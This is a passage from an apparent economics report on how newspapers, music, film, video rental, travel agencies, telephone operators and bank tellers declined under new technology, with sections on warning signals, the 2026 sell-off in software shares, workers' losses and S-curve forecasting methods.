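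Elsewhere, the price of the old product was a poor guide to the coming decline. Families were still paying $1,500 or more for a printed Britannica in the year its sales peaked. In music, the 99-cent song went on sale in 2003, four years after revenue had begun to fall. And if Seamans and Zhu are right about subscriptions, newspapers raised subscription prices while their other prices fell, so a forecaster watching the price on the front page would have thought the publisher was confident.

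Airline commissions were a much clearer warning. In 1995, Delta capped the commissions it paid travel agents, two years before agency employment peaked and about five years before agency revenue dipped. The cap was public from the day it took effect, and it directly reduced the agencies' income.

This signal was a better guide to the direction of agency employment than to its pace, since agencies shed most of their jobs in two bursts several years apart. It was misleading about revenue, because the dip in revenue did not last, at least by the official measure, which probably includes online agencies.

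Growth can also slow well before revenue falls. According to Pew Research Center, newspaper revenue grew 7 percent a year from 1950 to 1999 but only 0.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2006. The slowdown began about five years before advertising peaked, but because it overlapped with the 2001 recession, publishers could reasonably blame the economy for several years. It is also possible to mistake the effects of a recession for lasting decline. Travel agencies' revenue fell more steeply than newspapers' in that recession and then recovered.

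New customers might give an earlier sign than total sales, because existing customers often stay out of habit or because they have already bought the equipment. In photography, a household's choice of camera determined whether it would need film for years afterwards. The closest measure of those lost customers is Kodak's estimate of how much digital cameras had slowed film sales in 2002. Photofinishing revenue was still close to its peak that year and began to fall faster the next, so the signal came about a year ahead. But Kodak expected only a slightly larger effect in 2003, which gave little hint of the double-digit falls of 2004 and 2005.

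Economists studying AI now watch entry-level hiring, because employers can stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. Official figures for the older industries don't separate junior staff, so this section uses total employment instead. Employment peaked five years before revenue in video rental and one year before revenue in photofinishing, but newsroom employment peaked a year after advertising. Employment across newspaper publishing as a whole peaked in 1990, which would have misled a forecaster looking for the start of the online collapse, because that came fifteen years later and the earlier decline had a different cause.

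Newspapers announced job cuts closer to the peak in advertising. In 2005, the peak year, the New York Times said it would cut nearly 60 newsroom jobs and the Los Angeles Times 85, according to Pew Research Center's *Tough Times for Print Journalism* (2006). The Philadelphia Inquirer cut 15 percent of its newsroom. It had also cut 15 percent five years earlier, just before the industry's advertising dipped and recovered.

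### Share prices

Share prices are an appealing signal because they are public, change daily, and in principle reflect the profits investors expect for years to come.

Newspaper share prices gave a warning, though not an early one. Listed publishers lost 20.5 percent of their market value in 2005 and 2006, while the Dow Jones industrial average reached a record, according to *Newspaper shares down 20 per cent* (2007), citing Alan Mutter, a former newspaper editor. Investors were therefore selling around the 2005 peak in advertising revenue, up to two years before revenue first dropped sharply.

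Analysts still underestimated the decline. Dirks, Van Essen's *Wall Street Sours on Newspaper Stocks as Threats from the Internet Multiply* quotes one pessimistic analysis, which forecast that operating margins would slip from roughly 22 percent in 2005 to 20 percent in 2010. Advertising revenue fell 48 percent over those years, and an analyst who had foreseen that would hardly have expected margins to hold up so well. Many publishers thought even this mild pessimism was misplaced. O'Reilly (2008), then president of the World Association of Newspapers, called commentary on the industry "incredibly unsophisticated" and complained about the investment banks' reports.

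Individual share prices could be misleading. Shares in Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, rose 65 percent over roughly the same period (MinnPost, 2008) because Rupert Murdoch's News Corp. paid a high price to buy the company.

*The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) argues that American share prices fell in the early 1970s because investors foresaw that information technology would make established companies obsolete. The firms that would profit from it did not yet exist or were not yet listed, so the market's total value fell years before their shares could raise it.

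*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the S&P 500 fell from 19.5 times earnings in December 1972 to 7.5 times two years later. Shares fell furthest in the sectors that used information technology most heavily. Oil-intensive sectors did no worse than others, which counts against the usual explanation that the oil crisis caused the crash. Share values also fell relative to the size of the economy, whereas Jovanovic argues that higher oil prices should have raised that ratio, because they should have hurt current earnings more than future ones.

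The explanation in the working-paper version of Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000) requires that investors anticipated the technology by early 1973, that established firms resisted it, and that the threat of takeover was too weak to force them to change. The first assumption is the hardest to accept, since Intel had developed only its second computer chip by late 1972.

*Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74* (Alpanda and Peralta-Alva, 2010) examines a stronger version of the oil explanation, in which expensive energy made firms' existing machinery obsolete. That would reduce the value of a company's capital as well as its current earnings, which would weaken Jovanovic's objection.

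Even if investors did foresee the computer, the crash would have been nearly useless for predicting when the disruption would come. The new firms arrived in large numbers only after the mid-1980s, more than ten years later. Selling all the large companies in 1973 as doomed incumbents would also have been a mistake, because by 1990 they had recovered the ground they had lost to small ones since the 1970s.

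*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) examines why shares in innovative firms surge and then fall during technological revolutions, and concludes that the pattern is unpredictable even though it is visible in hindsight. Researchers pick out these episodes knowing that the technology succeeded, something investors at the time did not know. The same selection affects the newspaper example, since people remember the fall in newspaper shares as a warning only because the industry then collapsed. Software shares fell nearly 40 percent in 2022, which Baker Boyer's *Software Stocks, AI Disruption, and the Importance of Diversification* attributes to rising interest rates, and few people now treat that drop as a warning.

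### What a forecaster could have used

Apart from the airline commissions, the signals with the longest leads were also the hardest to recognise at the time.

| Signal | Lead before revenue fell | Usable at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Classified rates at papers that relied on them | Up to 5 years | Barely; it took a comparison across cities, which Seamans and Zhu made in 2010 |
| Growth of newspaper revenue | About 5 years | Partly; for years it looked like an effect of the 2001 recession |
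| Airline commissions to travel agents | About 5 years, but revenue recovered | Yes, as a sign of direction |
| Kodak's estimate of lost film growth | About 1 year | Yes, but it gave little idea of the scale |
| Newspaper share prices | None before the peak; up to 2 years before the first large drop | Yes, though investors underestimated the fall |
| Total employment | From 5 years before the revenue peak to 1 year after it | Mostly in hindsight; a peak is recognisable only after several lower years |

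A publisher's own count of classified pages would probably have beaten all of these, but an outside forecaster rarely sees such figures.

### The 2026 fall in software shares

Early in 2026, investors decided that AI might do to business software what the internet had done to newspapers. Most of the affected companies sell software by subscription, a model known as software as a service (SaaS). In mid-January, Anthropic released Cowork, a version of its programming tool Claude Code for work other than coding. It then added plug-ins for legal, sales, marketing and data work, and a sell-off in software shares followed.

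The selling began with legal and data companies such as Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom and then broadened, according to Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026). By February 4, the S&P 500 software and services index had fallen for six straight sessions, losing about $830 billion (Reuters, *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*, 2026). The index fell more than 26 percent from late January to its low in April.

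*US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) describes investors' two main fears. The first was that companies might use AI to build their own software instead of renting it. The second was that AI might let customers employ fewer people, which would reduce revenue for the many vendors that charge per user, even if nobody cancelled a contract.

The S&P 500 was flat over the year to February 6 while a broader North American software index lost more than 20 percent, according to Struta (2026), so a general market decline does not explain the fall. The plug-ins cannot explain all of it either. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, had already lost about 45 percent in twelve months when WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026) appeared. Some of the selling also had little to do with judgements about AI. Gil Luria of the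 investment firm D.A. Davidson told Fortune (*Trillion dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path*, 2026) that falling prices were prompting other people to sell, which lowered prices further.

Ben Snider, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, drew the comparison with newspapers in a note quoted by Yahoo Finance Canada's *Goldman issues a blunt warning to beat-up software stock investors*. He wrote that newspaper shares fell by an average of 95 percent between 2002 and 2009 and stopped falling only when earnings forecasts did. More than half of that period came after advertising revenue had peaked, so the figure is weak evidence of when investors first saw the trouble.

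The same note suggests that investors expected something milder than a newspaper-style collapse, despite headlines about obsolescence. In September 2025, software shares sold for 36 times earnings, a price consistent with revenue growth of 15 to 20 percent, according to ChainCatcher's summary. After the price fell to about 20 times earnings, the implied growth was still 5 to 10 percent.

SaaS revenue has grown faster since the sell-off. Tedeschi (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse was more like a RenaiSaaS*, built an index from the payments that Stripe, a payments company, processes for an average of 72,000 SaaS businesses a week, excluding AI companies. The index rose 14 percent between the start of May and the end of December 2025, and 21 percent over an equally long period from January 2026. Growth at the typical business did slow, but the slowdown began in late 2025, before the sell-off, and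 growth had returned to its earlier trend by September 2026.

The index leaves out payments that customers make through other channels, which may matter most for the large companies whose shares fell. It also follows the same businesses from week to week, so a company that closes drops out instead of counting as a loss.

Investors have changed their minds too. The software index had its best quarter since 2020 between July and September, and on October 6 it reached its highest level since November 2025. Analysts' forecast for the sector's earnings growth in 2026 rose from 13.8 percent at the end of March to 20.6 percent. By Snider's test, software is not currently following newspapers. But rising forecasts are only modestly reassuring, given how much analysts underestimated the newspapers' decline.

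Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, calls the sell-off a misguided panic. Eight months of revenue is too little evidence for that conclusion, since newspaper advertising grew for ten years after its online competitors appeared. The episode does show that share prices are an unstable signal. A forecaster who relied on them would have predicted disruption in April and withdrawn the prediction by October, although the sector's total revenue did not fall in between.

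*The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong* (Selland, 2026) argues that the sellers were early and chose the wrong targets. One person can decide to replace a personal productivity program at little cost, but a company's central records system is much harder to remove. Selland therefore expects AI to replace personal tools first and large systems later, one workflow at a time.

Selland's claim can be tested in the same way as the effect of Craigslist, by comparing the most exposed companies with the rest. Average classified rates barely moved when Craigslist arrived, because the damage was confined to newspapers that depended on classifieds. Tedeschi separates software companies by age and country, and compares the total with the typical business, but doesn't separate companies by how easily customers could replace their products with AI. If Selland is right, growth should slow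 first at companies that sell personal productivity tools, while the sector's total is still rising.

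## How workers and firms adjusted

When an industry needs fewer people, employers can hire less, leave jobs unfilled when staff quit or retire, lay people off, close sites, or pay less. They usually do several of these at once. The mix affects who is harmed and how soon outsiders can see the decline.

### Unfilled vacancies, layoffs and pay

Suppose 100,000 people work in an occupation and 10 percent of them leave each year. With steady demand, employers hire 10,000 replacements. If they want to shrink the workforce by 5 percent, they can hire 5,000 people and lay off nobody. Employment falls only slightly, but the number of openings halves. Most of the harm falls on applicants who would otherwise have been hired, whom layoff counts don't include.

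This kind of shrinkage, called attrition, is limited by how fast people leave. If 10 percent of staff left each year, a complete hiring freeze would halve the workforce in six to seven years. Replacing half of those who left would extend that to more than thirteen years. A faster decline requires layoffs, closures or more people quitting.

American bank tellers are a current example. Their employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010, but job postings have fallen by almost two-thirds, according to Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Tellers*, updated in August 2026, projects a further loss of 44,700 jobs between 2025 and 2035, but also about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. Banks could make the whole cut by leaving some of those openings unfilled.

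Layoffs hurt existing staff and are easy to see. Closures, such as those of the large video rental chains, are the most visible, and they send many people with similar skills into the same local job market at once. Lower pay is the hardest change to detect from job counts, since an illustrator who accepts half her old fee still counts as employed.

### Swedish workers whose occupations declined

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) measured what a shrinking occupation cost the people already in it. They followed Swedes who were employed and aged 25 to 36 in 1985, and added up their earnings through 2013.

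To find the declining occupations, the researchers compared two editions of the US government's occupational handbook, published about thirty years apart. They classed an occupation as declining if its US employment fell by more than 25 percent between 1984 and 2016, then matched it to its Swedish equivalent. About 13 percent of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in these occupations, which included typists, office telephone operators and machine fitters.

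The economists compared these workers with others of the same sex, age, education, income and county. They also controlled for the handbook's 1986 growth forecasts, because people who had knowingly chosen a shrinking trade might have earned less anyway. Among the men with military enlistment test results, the two groups had similar cognitive skills after the basic controls.

Over 28 years, workers in declining occupations lost about 5 percent of their cumulative earnings, or roughly seventeen months of average pay. The loss was about 2 percent when they were compared with people in similar occupations and industries. They spent only 1 to 2 percent less time employed. Unemployment accounted for about a third of that lost time and retraining for just under a tenth.

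These are probably upper limits on the average loss. The comparison group worked in occupations that on the whole were likely to gain from new technology, so part of the gap may reflect that group's gains. Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on retraining may have kept losses down, although an earlier version of the study found similarly modest losses in the United States, estimated less precisely.

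Losses varied widely within occupations. People in the lowest-paid third of their occupation in 1985 lost 8 to 11 percent, or between two and three years' pay. Edin and colleagues point out that a simple economic model predicts the opposite. If typists can freely become cashiers, the best typists should lose more than the worst, because they give up a skill that set them apart. The results make more sense if switching is costly and abler workers find new jobs more quickly.

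The losses were generally smaller than those found in studies of mass layoffs, probably in part because employers can often shrink an occupation through retirement and reduced hiring. This gives workers time to move to other work without a period out of work. Losses in the declining occupations were worse during Sweden's recessions, when moving was presumably harder.

### When the job changes during a worker's absence

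In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss.

Braxton and Taska used the text of nearly all American online job vacancies to measure how much each occupation's computer and software requirements grew between 2007 and 2017. They combined this with survey data on people who had lost a job through no fault of their own. According to their summary of the research, earnings fell furthest for people from the occupations whose requirements had grown fastest, and this pattern came from those who left their old occupation.

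A laid-off bookkeeper, for example, might find that new bookkeeping jobs require software she has never used, and so take a lower-paid job that uses the skills she already has. This can happen even if the total number of bookkeeping jobs has not fallen.

Changing occupation seems to have limited workers' losses in the Swedish study, but in the study of Americans who had lost their jobs, the losses occurred among those who changed occupation. The results may differ because of who was moving. People who have lost their jobs may have to take whatever is available instead of waiting for a good offer in a growing field, as someone with a job can. Edin and colleagues include both kinds of mover in their model and show that forced moves can leave switchers worse off than people who stay.

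Technology can also hurt experienced workers in a growing occupation. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks, then followed individual workers through US administrative records. Labour-saving technology predicted lower earnings and more job losses for all workers. Technology that made labour more useful raised an occupation's total employment and wage bill, but predicted losses for its older or highly paid workers. Their expertise may have become less valuable, as in the bookkeeper's case.

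### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

None of these studies measures what happens to people who never get into the occupation. Researchers can measure this using the mechanisation of the American telephone network, because it happened city by city and eliminated mainly entry-level jobs.

In 1920 operators connected telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women did this job, most of them for AT&T, then the largest employer in the country. Dial telephones let callers make local connections themselves. AT&T's engineers began recommending dial equipment for large cities in 1917. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the final switch from operators to machines took a few minutes.

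In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used newspapers and company archives to date each city's switch to dial telephone service. The timing often varied between similar places. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a comparable mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Larger cities generally switched earlier, so they controlled for population. They concentrated on 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

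After the switch to machines, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. According to AT&T's internal memos, operator turnover was up to 40 percent a year. At 40 percent, a hiring freeze would halve the workforce in about sixteen months. But an exchange needed operators until the day the machines took over, so AT&T could not easily make the whole cut in advance through attrition.

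Feigenbaum and Gross traced more than 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next, ten years later. Many of the women had married and changed their names, so they used family trees that descendants and genealogists had built online to find them. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that still had manual exchanges.

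Operators whose city switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later, a reduction of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Operators who kept working were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those of their counterparts in manual cities. Few found other work in the telephone industry.

The US Department of Labor reported in a small 1933 survey that, a year after 78 telephone operators in two cities lost their jobs, the telephone company had rehired 18 and another 33 had found work in shops, offices, factories and elsewhere. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less.

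Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share of women aged 16 to 25 with a job did not measurably change. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share employed as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share employed as waitresses rose by 0.8 points. Much of the secretarial growth was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

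The new jobs were slightly worse, with the young women's average occupational pay falling by about 1 percent overall and by nearly 2 percent among those aged 16 to 20. The employment estimate is imprecise and, even by a loose statistical standard, only barely rules out the possibility that every lost operator job left one more young woman out of work. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, when other employers had less need for these women.

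The older operators lost most, even though the technology mainly eliminated jobs for beginners. Younger women could still choose another career, but this depended on other employers wanting similar skills, which may not happen if a technology reduces entry-level hiring in many occupations at once. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) notes that earlier technologies mostly replaced work that required little or moderate education, so new workers could find jobs at similar pay or study for longer. It is less clear which qualifications would protect them from generative AI.

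### New income, a specialised remainder, or exit

Firms and self-employed people responded to digital competition in ways that affected jobs very differently. Musicians who turned to touring played longer tours in bigger venues and sold more merchandise, according to Politano. This worked because a free recording is a poor substitute for a concert. But the extra money goes mainly to people who can draw a crowd, and recording engineers and session musicians probably gained much less.

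Newspapers tried to earn more from their readers, with less success. According to Pew Research Center figures, growth in circulation revenue between 2005 and 2022 replaced only about 2 percent of the advertising revenue the industry lost, though a few national papers may have built a good business on digital subscriptions.

After airlines stopped paying commissions, travel agents kept the customers who thought their help was worth a fee. These were probably people with complicated trips, or companies that wanted someone else to handle their bookings. Travel agencies now have about half as many jobs as they did at their peak.

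Similarly, telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies after local calls became automatic. This work was harder and went to older, more experienced women. The specialised work that remains after automation can therefore protect some existing staff while closing the usual way into the occupation.

Video rental shops had few other ways to earn money. A touring band offers something its recordings do not, but a rental shop's main asset was a shelf of films that customers could also get by post and later online. When a rental chain closes, its employees have less time to look for other work than they would under gradual attrition, and they are more likely to face the losses that Braxton and Taska describe.

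### Cash machines and bank tellers

Economists often cite bank tellers to show that automation can leave employment intact. The first cash machine at an American bank opened on Long Island in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). The number of machines grew to about 100,000 by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015, and teller employment rose for most of that time. econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) gives figures for machines and tellers from 1985 to 2002, and the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* gives longer-run teller estimates.

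| Year | Bank tellers | Cash machines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Just under 300,000 | Very few | Ford School |
| 1985 | 500,000 | 60,000 | econlife |
| 2002 | 527,000 | 352,000 | econlife |
| 2010 | About 600,000 | No figure | Ford School |
| 2025 | 339,200 | No figure | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | No figure | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The figures come from different sources, so small changes between them mean little, but the rise and later fall are far too large to result from differences in definitions.

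Cash machines reduced the number of tellers a branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. If each branch needs a third fewer tellers, a bank has to run 50% more branches to employ the same number. American banks opened enough branches to keep the total number of tellers growing. James Bessen, who taught at Boston University's law school, explains that tellers' work also changed. Handling cash became less important and talking to customers more important, since a teller who knew the customers could help sell them profitable financial products.

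Cash machines were only one reason banks opened more branches. Another was that Congress removed most of the remaining limits on opening branches across state lines in 1994. Teller employment grew by only 5 percent between 1985 and 2002, much more slowly than American employment as a whole. Without the machines, banks might have opened fewer branches or hired more tellers for each one, and we can't tell from these totals which effect was larger.

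The number of full-time tellers continued to rise, from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series from a household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, an employer survey that includes part-time staff, put the total at 607,960. In June 2011 President Obama used cash machines as an example of technology that let businesses manage with fewer workers, although forty years of teller employment appeared to contradict him.

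By 2025 there were about 44 percent fewer tellers than in 2007. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline in branches to customers banking online and depositing cheques by phone. Cash machines had taken over one of the tellers' tasks, but customers often still came to the branch. Online banking removed the reason to visit, so banks began closing branches, reversing the expansion that had protected tellers' jobs. Newer machines now threaten tellers' remaining work too, because some can issue debit cards and others let one teller serve customers at several branches by video.

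A forecaster who took 1969, when ATMs arrived in the United States, as the start date would find a lag of about forty years before teller employment began to fall. Neither that lag nor the long period of job growth within it would help predict the effect of online banking, which began much later and worked through a different mechanism. If the official projection is right, teller employment will drop below half its 2007 level in about 2033.

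### Watching total employment

Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, although nearly a third of the telephones in AT&T's network had dials by then. The network was growing so quickly that it needed more operators even as machines replaced them in one city after another. By 1940, when 60 percent of telephones had dials, the companies employed 153,000 operators, only 16 percent fewer than in 1930. The fall was 5 percent if switchboard operators at hotels, hospitals and other businesses are included.

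The number of young, white, American-born women working as telephone company operators, who had held most of these jobs, fell by 61 percent. Over the same decade, the number of other operators at these companies rose by almost half. A forecaster watching only the total would have seen growth in the 1920s and a mild decline during the Depression that had an obvious economic explanation.

Total employment will probably show displacement late if employers start by hiring less, and it may not show the harm to workers at all if they cut pay or replace beginners with experienced staff. Vacancies, new hires by age and earnings per worker should change sooner. But hiring also falls when the economy slows or when fewer people quit and need replacing. A drop in hiring is better evidence of displacement if it is much larger than the drop in similar occupations that the technology does not affect.

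The total fall in employment is also a poor measure of harm. A 30 percent fall over fifteen years, mostly from firms leaving vacancies unfilled, might cost the average incumbent worker no more than the few percent of earnings that Edin and colleagues found. If closures caused the same fall in one year, many more people would be looking for work at once, and each would probably lose much more.

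## Turning a past timeline into a forecast

The simplest way to use a past industry's timeline is direct transfer, which takes the industry's lag and halving time and counts them from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Craigslist and the early online job boards appeared in about 1995, and newspaper advertising had roughly halved by 2010, fifteen years later. Fifteen years from November 2022 is late 2037. The five timelines instead used the first year below half the peak, which was 2013 for newspaper advertising and moves the forecast to 2040. That rule gives these dates for all five industries:

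| Past case | Years from start date to revenue halving | Forecast for revenue | Years from start date to employment halving | Forecast for employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded music | 11 | 2033 | Did not halve | None |
| Film (photofinishing) | 13 | 2035 | 10 | 2032 |
| Video rental | 13 | 2035 | 11 | 2033 |
| Travel agencies | Did not halve | None | 14 | 2036 |
| Newspapers (advertising; newsroom jobs) | 18 | 2040 | 24 | 2046 |

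The revenue forecasts range from 2033 to 2040 and the employment forecasts from 2032 to 2046. A forecaster who leaves out the two series that never halved is assuming that the new case will be a collapse.

Even for a sector that does collapse, the range of the four revenue cases is too narrow. If the next collapse resembles those cases as much as they resemble one another, it has a one-in-five chance of being the fastest of the five and a one-in-five chance of being the slowest, so it has a two-in-five chance of falling outside the range.

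Each transferred timeline also implies a date for the peak, which the forecaster can check sooner than the halving date. Revenue would have peaked in 2022 on the music timeline, and would peak in 2026 on the film timeline, 2028 on the video rental timeline and 2032 on the newspaper timeline. A sector whose revenue is still growing at the end of 2026 is a poor match for music, but it could still follow newspapers. Once a peak is visible, the forecaster can drop the lag and transfer only the halving time. This gives a narrower range for revenue, seven to eleven years instead of eleven to eighteen for the full interval including the lag, but the forecaster has to wait for the decline to start.

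Applying a past industry's timeline to AI also carries over the effects of chance events. The 2008 recession began about twelve years after travellers could first book flights online, so the travel agency timeline implicitly places a similar recession in about 2034. Without the recession, the transferred date for agency employment would be about 2046 instead of 2036. The start date also affects the forecast, and moving video rental's from 1998 to 2007, when streaming launched, would bring that revenue forecast forward from 2035 to 2026.

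Direct transfer assumes that the old and new start dates mark equivalent events, and that all the factors that set the old pace, including the business cycle, will recur at about the same strength. It does not use sales data from the new product.

### Fitting a curve to early sales

New products often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new buyers, which gives an S-shaped curve. In curve fitting, the forecaster matches such a curve to the first few years of sales and extends it.

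The Fisher–Pry model, which Fisher and Pry published in 1970, describes a new technology taking market share from an old one:

f/(1 − f) = exp(k(t − t0))

Here f is the new technology's share of the market, t is time in years, t0 is when that share reaches 50 percent, and k sets the speed. The left side is the number of units the new technology sells for each unit of the old. In the model, this ratio grows by the same percentage every year.

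Takeover time, the years needed to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market, follows directly. At 10 percent the ratio is 1/9, and at 90 percent it is 9, so it has to grow 81-fold. Setting exp(k × takeover time) equal to 81 gives:

takeover time = ln(81)/k ≈ 4.39/k

In a hypothetical market, a substitute's share rises from 2 to 5 percent in a year. The ratio of its share to the rest of the market grows from 0.0204 to 0.0526, a factor of 2.58, and the natural logarithm of that factor gives k, about 0.95. Takeover time is then about 4.6 years, and the substitute reaches half the market 3.1 years after reaching 5 percent.

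Those shares would probably come from a survey, and surveys can easily be off by a percentage point. The takeover time is about 6.2 years if the second reading should have been 4 percent, and about 3.9 years if it should have been 6 percent. If the first reading could also be off by half a point, the range widens to between 3.1 and 9.1 years.

More readings would reduce that error. They help much less with the ceiling, the share at which the substitute stops gaining. Fisher and Pry assumed that a substitution which has reached a few percent will run to completion, but some buyers may never switch. To allow for that, the forecaster replaces the 1 in the formula with a ceiling, L, so the left side becomes f/(L − f). The same two readings then fit very different futures:

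| Assumed ceiling | k | Share one year after the second reading | After two years | After five years | When the old product loses half the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 12% | 26% | 86% | After 3.1 years |
| 50% | 0.98 | 11% | 22% | 47% | Never quite |
| 20% | 1.10 | 10% | 15% | 20% | Never |

A year later, the three forecasts are still within about two percentage points of one another, too close to tell apart with any confidence using the same survey. By the fifth year, the industry has lost almost all of its market in the first forecast, nearly half in the second and a fifth in the third. With a ceiling of 50 or 20 percent, the substitute never reaches 90 percent of the market, so strictly speaking it has no takeover time.

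A Fisher–Pry curve forecasts market share, so the forecaster also has to make assumptions about market size and price to estimate when the old industry's revenue will halve. If the whole market doubles while the substitute takes half of it, the old industry sells as much as before. If the substitute forces prices down, the old industry's revenue can halve well before its share does.

The Bass model, from 1969, describes people adopting something for the first time:

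dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. The coefficient of innovation, p, measures people's tendency to adopt regardless of what others do, and the coefficient of imitation, q, measures the influence of those who have already adopted. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.4, holdouts adopt at a rate of 1 percent a year at first and 21 percent a year once half of the eventual adopters have joined.

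*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, gives the time until new adoptions peak as ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, which is 9.0 years for these values. Raising p to 0.03 shortens this to 6.0 years, although it adds only two early adopters a year for every hundred people.

When there is too little data to estimate q, a forecaster can borrow it from earlier products. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing notes, puts the average q between 0.38 and 0.53. If p is negligible, the Bass curve has the same shape as the Fisher–Pry curve, with q in place of k, so adoption would take 8 to 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adopters. The invented substitute is about twice as fast. Borrowing q is another form of historical analogy, so the forecaster has to defend the choice of products as carefully as the choice between newspapers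 and music.

The basic Bass model never removes an adopter, so someone who tries a chatbot once and gives it up counts the same as someone who cancels a contract with a translator. Langrené and colleagues describe later versions that subtract people who stop using a product or that let the adoption rate change with price. Each addition requires another number that the forecaster may not have.

### Why early curves mislead

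*Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that forecasts are especially useful early in a technology's development, when fitted S-curves are most uncertain. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) attributes this uncertainty to the early data, which contain plenty of information about the initial growth rate but hardly any about whatever will eventually slow the growth, because it has barely had any effect yet.

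Growth curves with different ceilings can rise at exactly the same rate until each reaches half its ceiling. On such curves, a product heading for 20 percent of a market and one heading for 100 percent would have identical records up to 10 percent, so a forecaster with perfect data up to that point could not tell them apart.

Real markets can behave similarly if early buyers differ from later ones. The first companies to replace commissioned illustrations with AI images might be those that cared least about the artist's style. Their rate of switching would then be a poor guide to how quickly publishers who choose artists for their style would switch.

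Fitted curves also tend to underestimate how long growth will continue and how far it will go. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates put the ceiling at around twice the current level, and the point where growth starts to slow close to the present. They cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, when by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Forecasters have likewise predicted an imminent peak in world oil production for decades, despite having far more data than anyone has on AI.

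Product sales show the same bias. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examines twelve innovations and finds that the Bass model's estimate of market size grows as later observations are added. On average, a 10 percent rise in the number of adopters came with a 5 percent rise in the estimated market size and a 10 percent fall in the estimate of q. In simulations where the true values were known, the method could underestimate the market size by 20 percent and overestimate q by 30 percent. Making the model more flexible increased the drift in its estimates.

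Modis (2007), a physicist who has fitted thousands of these curves, is more hopeful in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*. He says that with data covering half the curve and an error of about 10 percent on each point, the estimated ceiling should be within 20 percent of the true value 95 percent of the time. His own forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later, just inside that margin. He also warns that fitted curves tend to underestimate the ceiling, so he fits the data several ways and keeps the highest reasonable answer.

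Modis's margin comes from simulated data that followed a logistic curve, the same S-shape as Fisher–Pry. Sandberg and colleagues doubt that a forecaster can know in advance that real data will do the same. Their objection seems decisive for a substitute with 5 percent of a market, because Modis's margin requires data from about half the curve, and the forecaster cannot know how much of the curve 5 percent represents without knowing the ceiling.

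Forecasters usually either estimate the ceiling from early data or fix it at 100 percent. An estimate from early data will probably be too low, so the forecast will predict too little disruption. Fixing the ceiling at 100 percent will predict too much if some customers never switch.

Sandberg and colleagues recommend using knowledge from outside the data. In a test repeated 500 times, they estimated a curve's ceiling from five noisy early points. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These results may overstate how well the method works, because they first assumed that every ceiling from 0 to 2 was equally likely, and the middle of that range is the true value. For an industry facing AI, the more useful outside knowledge would be which customers could switch and what stops them.

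### Bottlenecks and the old technology's room to improve

*Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) proposes that how fast a new technology replaces an old one depends on both the bottlenecks around the new technology and the old one's room to improve. The paper distinguishes between how well a technology performs as built and how well it performs in use. An electric car may be excellent, for example, but a driver with nowhere to charge it gets little benefit. Meanwhile, petrol cars can keep improving through better engines and cleaner fuel.

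They tested it on ten generations of lithography equipment (the machines that print circuit patterns on computer chips) sold between 1972 and 2009. These were convenient cases because every new generation outperformed the old one at launch, and customers were well informed and wanted better performance. Even so, some generations took over quickly and others never did.

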